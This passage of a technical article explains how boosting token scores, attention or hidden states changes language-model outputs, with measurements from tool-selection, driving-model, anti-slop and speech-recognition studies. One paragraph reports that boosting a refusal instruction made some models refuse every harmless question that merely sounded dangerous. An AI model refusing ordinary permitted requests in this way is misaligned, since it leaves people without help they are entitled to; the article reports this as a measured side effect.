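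As the boost rose from −12 to 12, the right tool's average probability across four models went from 18% to 90%, a 41-fold increase in its odds. Over the same range, the definition's attention odds in a head with fixed scores grow by a factor of e^24, or about 26 billion. The 41-fold figure comes from probabilities averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't describe any single prompt exactly, but averaging can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

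A model can also fail to pick the tool whose definition gets the most attention. On 900 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, three models made 198 wrong choices. In 80% of them, the right tool's definition got more attention than any other tool's, compared with 21% expected by chance.

Chen then tried several ways of correcting the failures:

| Change | Failures corrected | Correct choices broken |
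|---|---|---|
| Attention boost of 8 on the right definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| The same boost, leaving out the tool's name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| Vector added to the hidden states | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Output boost on the tool's name | 59.1% | 0% |
| Definition moved to the front of the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Definition repeated in the prompt | 16.7% | 4.1% |

The first two rows show that the boost's effect depends heavily on the content of the boosted tokens. When they include the name, the model can partly copy it from the definition. Without the name, the same boost made correct choices wrong at nearly the rate it fixed failures. Because there were far more correct choices than failures, overall accuracy fell from 78.0% to 57.4%.

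Because changing the prompt helped little, Chen concludes that the failures arise in the late layers, which don't act on the attention the right tool already gets. But repeating a definition should only about double its attention odds, while a boost of 8 multiplies them by 2,981. That gap may explain much of the difference in results. A boost of 0.7, which also about doubles the odds, would have been a fairer comparison.

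In these tests, the model had to choose from a list of names. When the models instead wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time without a boost, about 95% with a boost of 1, 94% with 2, 61% with 4 and 20% with 8. Beyond a small boost, the odds of naming the right tool fell while that tool's attention odds kept growing.

The effect also depended on the layer. In two of the models, the right tool had an average probability of 67% without a boost. A boost of 8 in only the last quarter of the layers raised this to 91%, compared with 77% when Chen applied it in all layers. Boosting either of the first two quarters lowered the probability to about a third.

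### A dose-response test in a driving model

The cleanest measurement of how the effect grows with the boost comes from a driving model. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) studied Alpamayo-R1, which takes in camera video, writes a short explanation of its intended manoeuvre, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In 50 computer-generated lane-change scenes, a detector located the vehicle ahead, and the researchers boosted the tokens for that part of the picture in the last 8 of the model's 36 layers.

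The path generator uses random numbers, so the study ran each scene with and without the boost from the same random seed. With a boost of zero, the two paths were identical, so any difference at other settings came from the boost. Without this pairing, random variation would have hidden the effect. In three scenes run with several seeds, changing the seed moved the path by an average of 3.23 metres, about 30 times as much as a boost of 4 did.

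The average distance between the paired paths grew with every increase in the boost, from under 1 cm at a boost of 0.5 to about 17 cm at a boost of 4, where the attention multiplier is 55. At a boost of 4, the largest sideways shift in each scene averaged about 38 cm, and in one scene it reached about 140 cm.

The distance grew faster than in proportion to b, since proportional growth to 17 cm at a boost of 4 would imply about 2 cm at 0.5. The read-out formula gives such a curve when the boosted tokens start with a small share, because the shift is then roughly proportional to e^b − 1. This match is only suggestive, because the later steps could also make the curve bend, and no one could have predicted 17 cm from the multiplier of 55.

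Prasad and colleagues also varied which layers received a boost of 4, using five scenes:

| Boosted layers | Average path change | Average of the largest sideways shifts |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Middle 8 | 9.7 cm | 11.5 cm |
| Last 4 | 11.5 cm | 13.0 cm |
| Last 8 | 16.7 cm | 57.8 cm |
| Last 16 | 42.0 cm | 109.2 cm |
| All 36 | 67.6 cm | 205.5 cm |

Applying the multiplier in all 36 layers changed the path more than 30 times as much as applying the same multiplier in only the first 8. Five scenes are too few to trust the exact figures, but the differences are large.

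Boosting early layers had almost no effect in the driving model but did serious harm in Chen's tests. One possible reason is that Chen's boost was active while the model read the prompt, so an early change could alter how it represented every later token. The driving model was boosted only while it generated the path, after it had processed the video.

The written explanation never changed, even when the researchers raised the temperature to 1. Prasad and colleagues logged every attention calculation and found that the boost had never reached the part of the model that writes the text. Their software adds the boost to the attention mask, which the path generator uses, but the text is written with a faster attention routine that has no mask. The unchanged text is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning is more robust to attention boosts than its path, and how the text would respond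 to a boost is still unknown.

Chen had a similar problem with Phi-3.5-mini, where the right tool's probability stayed at 16.4% for every boost because the model's code ignored the altered mask. A result that doesn't change at all is a reason to check whether the boost was applied.

With the boost, the path tended to shift towards the vehicle, which might be the opposite of what a developer wants when drawing the model's attention to a hazard. Prasad and colleagues did not boost other parts of the picture for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that the path responded to the vehicle in particular. A control like the random-token test by He and colleagues would settle this.

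### Adding a vector instead of a number

Activation steering, which Bigelow and colleagues used to change a model's persona, adds a vector αv to a token's internal vector, or hidden state, where α is the strength. The effect is simplest to calculate at the last layer. Write w_i for token i's row in the output matrix. Ignoring the normalisation that comes just before this step, adding αv raises that token's output score by α(w_i·v). The ratio of token i's probability to token j's is therefore multiplied by

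e^(α(w_i − w_j)·v)

This is an output boost with a separate b for each token, so the probability ratio between any two tokens i and j changes unless w_i·v equals w_j·v. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) gives the example of a vector that is intended to shift probability from male words to female ones but also makes the unrelated word "friend" more likely.

In earlier layers, activation steering also changes attention. The model computes a token's key and value from its hidden state, so adding a vector to that state can change both the token's share of attention and the content it contributes. An attention boost changes only the share, at least within the same layer.

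Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use this to compare steering with prompting. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token gives a head exactly the same read-out as appending a new token to the prompt. Suppose the existing token has an exponentiated score of 2 and a value of 10, and the new token would have 3 and 20. To match their combined effect, the steered token needs an exponentiated score of 5 and a value of (2 × 10 + 3 × 20)/5, or 16. An ordinary attention boost can raise its score by the required ln(5/2), or 0.92, but can't raise its value by the required 6.

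The match holds for a family of related queries and becomes less accurate for queries further from that family. It applies to a single head with the rest of the context held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that it extends to a whole model.

Steering seems to work through attention shares to varying degrees. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Freezing the attention shares in every layer reduced steering performance by only about 9%, so most of the effect must have come through the values. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies vectors added to the queries, which work by redirecting attention, and finds that stronger steering more often draws attention away from the tokens a head relies on.

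### What happens as the vector gets stronger

Steering at the last layer gives token i a boost of αm_i, where m_i = w_i·v. As α grows, most tokens with a positive boost gain probability for a while and then lose it, even though their boosts keep growing. Suppose "ecstatic" has an m of 3, "happy" has 2 and every other token has 0.

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 97.9% |
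| 1 | 1.8% | 12.9% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 44.1% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 47.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.001% |

"Happy" peaks at about 52% when α is 2.5, then loses ground to "ecstatic". The reason is that the slope of a token's probability p_i, as α increases, is

p_i × (m_i − average m)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. Steering moves probability to tokens with a high m, so the average keeps rising. A token gains until the average passes its own m, and from then on it loses. Only the tokens with the highest m gain throughout, and only those with the lowest lose throughout.

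Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model that has no attention layers, has a vocabulary split into separate concepts, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Their v is the average hidden state over texts that express a concept, minus the average over texts that don't. In this model, the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those of tokens within it. The combined probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising with α along an S-shaped curve, as that of "ecstatic" and "happy" does in the table.

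They also calculate the harm to the model's predictions, measured by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. For small α, it rises by

½ × α² × (variance of m)

averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. Doubling a weak steering vector therefore quadruples the harm.

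Real transformers normalise the final vector, which changes the outcome at very high strengths. As α grows, αv outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and normalisation scales the result back to its usual size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output scores approach those the model would compute from v alone. In that limit, the prompt has no influence, and the probabilities approach fixed values instead of 1 for one token and 0 for the rest.

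They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The tokens that were most likely at α = 200 mostly rose and then fell in probability, as predicted, but a few kept rising. With a vector for joy, the likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as α moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at high strengths.

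The S-curve for whole concepts was less reliable. To measure it, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. Most curves had the predicted shape, but some dipped partway. In one case, the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early rise that had caused the dip. In others, steering made punctuation the most likely output. The judge also accepted any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score doesn't mean the text was usable.

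The straight-line relation that Bigelow and colleagues found between steering strength and log-odds held roughly for strengths between −3 and 3 with three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with two others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which a model's output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strength at which the output expresses the concept most often without raising cross-entropy beyond a chosen limit. The peaks fall at different strengths in different contexts, so a strength that works for one prompt may be too weak or too strong for the next.

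## What happens to tokens that were not chosen

A boost that is too strong does its harm mostly through the tokens nobody chose. If those tokens' chosen rivals start with a joint share of p, the boost raises the total that softmax divides by from 1 to 1 + (e^b − 1)p. At a single step, this gives the exact effect on every unboosted token:

new share = old share / (1 + (e^b − 1)p)

The table gives the fraction of their old shares that unboosted tokens keep, for different starting shares of the chosen tokens.

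| Boost | Chosen tokens start at 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9998% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 85.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 99.999% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 61.0% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 87.2% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

A boost of 5 on a token with a 1% probability cuts every other token's probability to 40% of its former value. The same boost on a token with a one-in-a-million probability hardly changes the others.

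### Why preserved ratios don't prevent harm

The unboosted tokens keep their ratios to one another. Suppose that after "The patient is allergic to", a model gives "penicillin" a probability of 90%, "amoxicillin" 9% and "flower" 1%. Adding 5 to the score of "flower" raises its probability to 60% and lowers the other two to 36.4% and 3.6%. "Penicillin" is still ten times as likely as "amoxicillin", but the model now writes "flower" more often than not. A boost can therefore do harm even though it preserves these ratios, because they only determine how often each unboosted token appears when the model doesn't write the boosted one.

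Sampling filters can break even this guarantee. Suppose three unboosted tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 19%, and the chosen token has 1%. Before the boost, a top-p filter set to 0.9 keeps the three unboosted tokens. After a boost of 5, the chosen token has 60% and the others have 20%, 12% and 8%. The top three now add up to 92%, so the filter removes the fourth, which the model would have written about one time in five without the boost.

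### Accumulation over a text

A boost that has little effect at any one step can still change a long text. Suppose "flower" has a probability of 0.0001 at every step. A boost of 5 raises that to 0.0146 and lowers the probability of every other token by only 1.5% in relative terms. If the steps are independent, the expected number of flowers over 500 steps rises from 0.05 to 7.3. A boost of 3 would raise it to about 1, and with a boost of 2 the word would appear in about three out of ten texts.

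Boosting a list of words makes this much worse. A hundred words with a probability of 0.0001 each have a combined probability of 1%, and a boost of 5 to each word's score raises that to 60%. About 300 of the 500 tokens would then come from the list.

A boost does damage mainly when the word is slightly possible at almost every step. The effect is smaller for a word that fits in only a few places. If "flower" has a 5% chance at one of 500 steps and almost none at the others, a boost of 5 raises its expected count only to about 0.9.

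Earlier steps also affect later ones, since language models often become more likely to use a word once it has appeared. Suppose the first "flower" raises the word's chance at later steps tenfold, to 0.001. Without a boost, this raises the expected count over 500 steps only from 0.05 to 0.06. With a boost of 5, it raises the expected count from 7 to about 57, because the chance after the first appearance is 12.9% per step.

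Feedback also changes the ratios between tokens that nobody boosted. Once the model has written "To reheat the soup, use a microwave", "bowl" probably becomes more likely relative to "saucepan" later in the text. The rule about preserved ratios applies to two distributions for the same context, and the contexts differ after the first changed word.

### Fragments, capitals and substitutes

A boost applies to tokens rather than whole words. In its example of suppressing "time", OpenAI sets a bias of −100 on two token IDs, one for the word with a leading space and one for the word without. The word can still appear with a capital letter or as a sequence of smaller tokens. If a word is made of several tokens, a boost on one of them also affects every other word that contains that token.

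Capital letters cause trouble for positive boosts too. *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in speech recognition, where users list names for the software to favour. A vocabulary may have a token for "he" at the start of a word but none for "He", so "hello" and "Hello" can split into different tokens, and a boost for "hello" then misses "Hello". Listing each phrase in lower case, title case and capitals makes the list longer and still misses mixed-case spellings.

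Bataev and colleagues instead accept every sequence of tokens whose letters spell the phrase, regardless of case. They then have to keep longer sequences from getting larger total boosts. If each token received a boost of 5, a word spelled out in five single letters would receive 25, while the same word as one token would receive 5. That difference of 20 would multiply the odds in favor of the letter-by-letter spelling by 485 million. Their method sets a running total for each position in the word and boosts each token by the difference between the totals at its end and its start, so every spelling receives the same total boost.

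Suppressing a token raises the probabilities of the others. Banning a token with probability p divides every other token's probability by 1 − p. If "pot" had 80% and "saucepan" 8%, banning "pot" would raise "saucepan" to 40%. OpenAI gives "saucepan" as a likely replacement when "pot" is banned. An unsuitable word with 1% would also rise, to 5%.

### What large bans do to a model's writing

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from bans while trying to remove phrases that language models overuse. The name "Elara", for example, appeared about 85,500 times as often in stories by Gemma-3-12B as in human writing.

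An ordinary ban sets the first token of each unwanted phrase to −100. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", this also rules out every other word that begins with the token "cat". The researchers' own sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes normally, and the software keeps the probabilities from each step.
2. When a banned phrase is complete, the software returns to the phrase's first token.
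3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again, using only tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

Step 3 is a boost of about −23s, since the natural logarithm of 10^10 is about 23. Even at full strength, this is a much weaker penalty than −100, and it applies only at the position where the phrase began, so "cat" remains available everywhere else.

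The researchers tested both methods on 1,000 writing prompts per setting, with GPT-5 judging spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Gemma scored 67.8 out of 100 without any ban. Token bans covering 8,000 patterns reduced the score to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The backtracking sampler removed all the unwanted patterns and scored slightly higher than the original model.

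The size of the list explains much of this gap. Banning the first tokens of 8,000 patterns must remove many ordinary word beginnings, and Paech and colleagues call a list that long overkill for most uses. The judge also penalised repetition, which favoured a method that removes overused phrases. An ordinary ban on a few single-token words should do far less harm.

A strength below 1 lets a phrase through when the model has no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" 99% and "Mural" 0.05%. A strength of 0.2, or a boost of −4.6, shrinks the lead from 1,980 to 1 to about 20 to 1. If the filter in step 4 requires at least a tenth of the top probability, "Tapestry" is still the only candidate. In a story where "Tapestry" led the next word by only 5 to 1, the same boost would put it behind by 20 to 1, and the filter would remove it.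 At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed 90% of the unwanted patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

Backtracking is slow because the model has to rewrite text after every match. Generation speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases. Their method lowers the score of a phrase's first token, raises the scores of several alternatives, and penalises any change in the remaining scores.

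The method penalises changes in scores rather than in shares because displacement can lower a token's share even if its score stays the same. A penalty on shares would count that loss as an error, so training would change scores that it should leave alone. The method removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns, and quality stayed between 67.3 and 68.9. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, removed about 81% and lowered quality by 5 to 13 points.

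Substitutes appear at this scale too. After the first round of bans, the researchers' software searches again for overused phrases, because new ones replace the banned ones.

### Errors on other words in speech recognition

Speech recognition gives the clearest measurements of harm to unchosen words, because researchers know what each speaker said. The software turns audio into tokens, and users can give it a list of names or technical terms it might otherwise miss. It then adds a bonus to the score of any token that continues a listed phrase. Researchers report the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) separately for listed words and all others.

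Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering*, tried fixed bonuses from 0 to 7 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. Each list contained all the rare words in the recording and 1,000 distractors (words the speaker didn't say).

| Bonus per token | Clear speech: listed words | Clear speech: other words | Harder speech: listed words | Harder speech: other words | Harder speech: all words |
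|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 1.6% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Bonuses of up to 5 hardly raised errors on the other words. On the harder recordings, raising the bonus from 5 to 7 lowered errors on listed words by 1.5 points and raised errors on other words by 0.8. Because only about a tenth of the words were on the list, the overall error rate rose from 5.0% to 5.6%.

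A bonus of 5 per token does little harm in speech recognition, even though a three-token name gets a total bonus of 15, which multiplies its odds by 3.3 million. This is because the audio is strong evidence against most names on the list, and the software removes the accumulated bonus if the match breaks off. An output boost on a chatbot has neither safeguard, so a boost of 5 can do much more damage when the chatbot has many reasonable ways to continue.

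The results held up on the test recordings. With a bonus of 5 and between 100 and 2,000 distractors, errors on listed words in the harder recordings fell from 23.3% to between 9.2% and 9.9%. Errors on other words were between 4.1% and 4.4%, compared with 4.3% without a bonus. These errors fell slightly with short lists, possibly because a correctly recognised name gives the software better context for the words after it.

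### False insertions

Huang and Wang's lists always included the rare words that the speaker used. In practice, many recordings contain no words from the user's list, so any listed word the software writes for them is a mistake. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, say that researchers have documented such false insertions, or over-biasing, as a fault of these methods from the beginning.

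*Boundary-Free Contextual Biasing* (Huzaifah, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two situations separately on Japanese recordings, counting wrong characters rather than wrong words. With 100 words on each list, the error rate fell from 24.13% to 22.34% where the speaker used a listed word and rose from 14.15% to 14.75% where the speaker didn't. Over the whole sample, it fell from 18.50% to 18.06%.

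That overall improvement depends on how often listed words come up. Judging by the figures, recordings with a listed word supplied about 44% of the text in the sample, but they make up under 9% of the full collection. If the sample had matched the collection's proportions, the boosts would have raised the overall error rate by about 0.4 points, to a little over 15%. They may still be worthwhile, because the software recognised 53.7% of listed words with the boosts, up from 29.1%, and a missed name often matters more than a few wrong characters elsewhere.

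Longer lists produce more false matches. When Huzaifah and colleagues increased the list from 100 words to 2,000 with strong boosts, recall (the share of spoken listed words that the software found) fell by 10.5 points, and precision (the share of listed words in the output that someone had said) fell to 80%. With boosts two thirds as strong, recall fell by 3 to 6 points and precision stayed above 95%.

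The worst failure came from a second model, whose tokens often contain several characters. A single token could receive the boost for several characters at once, and the output grew to 1.88 times the length of the correct text.

Training a model to use a list doesn't remove the problem. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) extended the speech recogniser Whisper so that each listed phrase became an extra token it could write. They gave it a list of 250 distractors that left out the words the speakers had used. On recordings of company earnings calls, the error rate on those missing words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%, and the rate on all other words rose from 12.7% to 13.9%. Most of the new errors were insertions.

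### Filtering the list

Before boosting a list of phrases, a system can remove those the speaker probably didn't say. Huang and Wang trained a small additional network to score each phrase against the audio. It keeps a phrase if its average score per token is higher than or close enough to the score for an empty phrase. With 2,000 distractors, this removed more than 99% of the list. At a bonus of 5, the error rate on the harder test recordings fell from 9.9% to 9.7% for listed words and from 4.4% to 4.2% for other words. The gain in accuracy was small because the bonus was already well chosen, but the search had far fewer phrases to check.

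Filtering helped more in Huber and Waibel's tests of speech models that receive the list in their prompt. They filtered the list by using Qwen3-Omni to check whether each word occurred in the recording. On the earnings calls, it kept 94% of the listed words that speakers had used. With 250 distractors, the filter cut another model's error rate on listed words from 16.4% to 12.1%, although its error rate on other words rose from 12.2% to 13.1%. When the list had no distractors, filtering raised the error rate on listed words from 9.4% to 10.8%, because the filter sometimes removed a word that the speaker had said.

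Companies that serve many users at once can avoid some distractors without a filter by keeping a separate list for each recording. Graphics processors handle many recordings together, and if those recordings shared a single list, it would boost one customer's product names in another customer's medical notes. Bataev and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA use separate lists and report no noticeable loss of speed.

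### What an attention boost takes from the context

Boosting attention to an instruction reduces attention to other context tokens by the same formula, where p is the instruction's share of attention in a head. Those other tokens may include the question the model has to answer.

Guardieiro and colleagues had a language model rate answers from 0 to 2 for relevance, or whether they tried to answer the user's question. In one example, the instruction told the model to express sadness, and the user asked how it would define art. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the answer scored 2. At 40%, the model only described its own sadness, and relevance fell to 0. InstABoost's relevance was 2 at multipliers of 3 and 19, though its fluency score dropped from 2 to 1. Over the whole task, SpotLight's relevance fell steeply as the target rose, while InstABoost's declined slightly. With activation steering,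 raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 instead made the answer repetitive and incoherent.

The researchers rescaled InstABoost's multipliers, from 3 to 19, to the same strength scale as the other methods' settings, but did not match the two methods by how much attention they move. The displacement formula allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the fraction of its original attention that every token outside the instruction keeps.

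| Instruction's share before | SpotLight, target 40% | InstABoost, multiplier 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 72% | 74% |
| 20% | 83% | 22% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |

In heads that already attend to the instruction, InstABoost takes much more attention from the question than SpotLight does, yet SpotLight harmed relevance more. This suggests that the model keeps track of the question using heads that normally ignore the instruction. In each of those heads, SpotLight takes more than a quarter of the other tokens' attention.

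Guardieiro and colleagues also derive a condition for when useful context stops counting. In their theory of competing rules, m rules from the instruction and k other rules apply at a given step, and a fact becomes true when its value reaches 2/3. Leaving aside a small error term, a rule from the context can still establish a fact if

μ / (m·e^B + k) ≥ 2/3

where μ is a constant that sets how strongly the layer's output affects the facts. With μ = 300, 10 instruction rules and 40 others, this holds for multipliers up to 41. But each step of the model's reasoning adds another competing rule. Once there are 400, the largest safe multiplier is 5, so a boost that was harmless at the start of a long answer may not be harmless later.

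For a target share t, the theory gives a point beyond which the context can't establish a new fact at all. If a single context rule supports the fact, that point is

t > 1 − (2/3)·k/μ

In the same example, the threshold is 91% with 40 competing rules and 11% with 400. This proof assumes that the instruction reaches the target, but SpotLight's formula falls short of it. Nobody knows the value of μ for a real language model, so a developer can't use the condition to decide where to stop.

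Tests of refusal show the same kind of loss. Venkateswaran and Contractor boosted an instruction to refuse harmful requests and then asked harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. As SpotLight's target rose, the models refused more harmful requests but answered fewer harmless ones. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless question. An extreme SpotLight target made the output incoherent.

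### Why the first tokens need separate treatment

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Its value vector usually adds little to the read-out, so a head that attends to it has little effect when no other token is relevant. Without a sink, softmax would force the head to spread 100% of its attention over tokens that affect the read-out more. The extra term in GPT-OSS's denominator, described earlier, serves the same purpose.

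Suppose the first token has 90% of a head's attention, the instruction has 1% and the question has 9%. The next table compares multiplying the instruction's odds by 10 with PASTA's method of suppressing everything outside the instruction by a factor of 100, with and without an exemption for the first token.

| Intervention | First token | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 9% |
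| Boost, first token exempt | 82.6% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Boost, first token included | 97.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Suppression, first token exempt | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Suppression, first token included | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% |

If the boost includes the first token, the question loses almost nine tenths of its attention while the instruction gains practically nothing. This could easily happen, because instructions often come first in a prompt. In Guardieiro and colleagues' formulas, the boosted instruction starts at the first position. SpotLight has a different problem in this head, which is that it adds no boost if the first token counts as part of the instruction, because the instruction's measured share of attention is already 91%.

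Suppressing the first token along with the rest of the context makes a nearly idle head draw half its read-out from the instruction. Exempting the first token avoids both problems, but it also weakens the intervention in heads with a strong sink. In this example, the instruction contributes only 1.1% of the read-out when the first token is exempt.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is a smaller boost. Huzaifah and colleagues compared this with a more elaborate control over when the software may override the model's leading candidates. With long lists, adjusting the boost's strength changed recall by 6 to 10 points, while adjusting the point at which the control took effect changed it by 1 to 3. Reducing the boost removed false insertions faster than it lost correct words, because most genuine corrections needed only a small boost.

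A cap on the chosen tokens' joint share directly limits how much probability the other tokens lose. If the cap is τ and the chosen tokens start with a joint share of p, each unboosted token keeps at least (1 − τ)/(1 − p) of its old share. With a cap of 30% and a starting share of 1%, each keeps at least about 71%. A fixed boost gives no such guarantee. The cap limits displacement at each step better than it limits accumulation over a whole text, since a 30% cap would still allow "flower" to take 150 places in a 500-token text.

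SpotLight sets a minimum share of attention for the chosen tokens, so it avoids the extreme displacement that a constant boost can cause. It may still take attention from other tokens in heads that carry the question. Not steering those heads should help, but PASTA selects heads by how well the model follows instructions, so its search could miss answers becoming less relevant.

It helps to restrict an output boost to tokens that the model already ranks as likely. One of Huzaifah and colleagues' settings boosts a listed word only if its next token is among the model's ten most likely. On a set of Chinese recordings, this raised recall from 88.6% to 93.9% and lowered the character error rate from 5.62% to 5.51%. A setting with a stronger boost and no restriction reached 94.5% recall, but the error rate rose to 6.43%. Because the boost strengths differed, the gap in error rate can't be attributed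 to the restriction alone. The restriction's drawback is that the boost can't help with a name when the model ranks its next character eleventh or lower.

Huzaifah and colleagues therefore make the boost depend on how much of a word has already matched. At a typical setting, the boost is 4 for the first character, 5.4 for the second and 6.2 for the third. The top-ten restriction applies near the start of a word, where a false match is most likely, and ends once enough characters have matched. On the Japanese recordings, this method matched or beat both fixed rules for the two main types of script, but its lead over the better rule was less than two points in each case.

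They also weaken the boost when matching by pronunciation, since a common sound pattern is weak evidence for a particular name. If a pronunciation occurs f times in a reference collection, they divide the boost by 1 + log₁₀(1 + f), so a pronunciation that occurs 999 times gets a quarter of the full boost. On the Chinese recordings, this reduced false insertions from 714 to 304 and lowered recall by only 0.2 points.

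The same idea would work for a chatbot. A developer who controls the decoding software and wants a word to appear once could remove its boost as soon as the model has written it. In the earlier example, "flower" would still almost certainly appear within 500 tokens, but the boost would no longer add to the word's higher chance of appearing again after its first use. The expected count would fall from about 57 to about 1.4.
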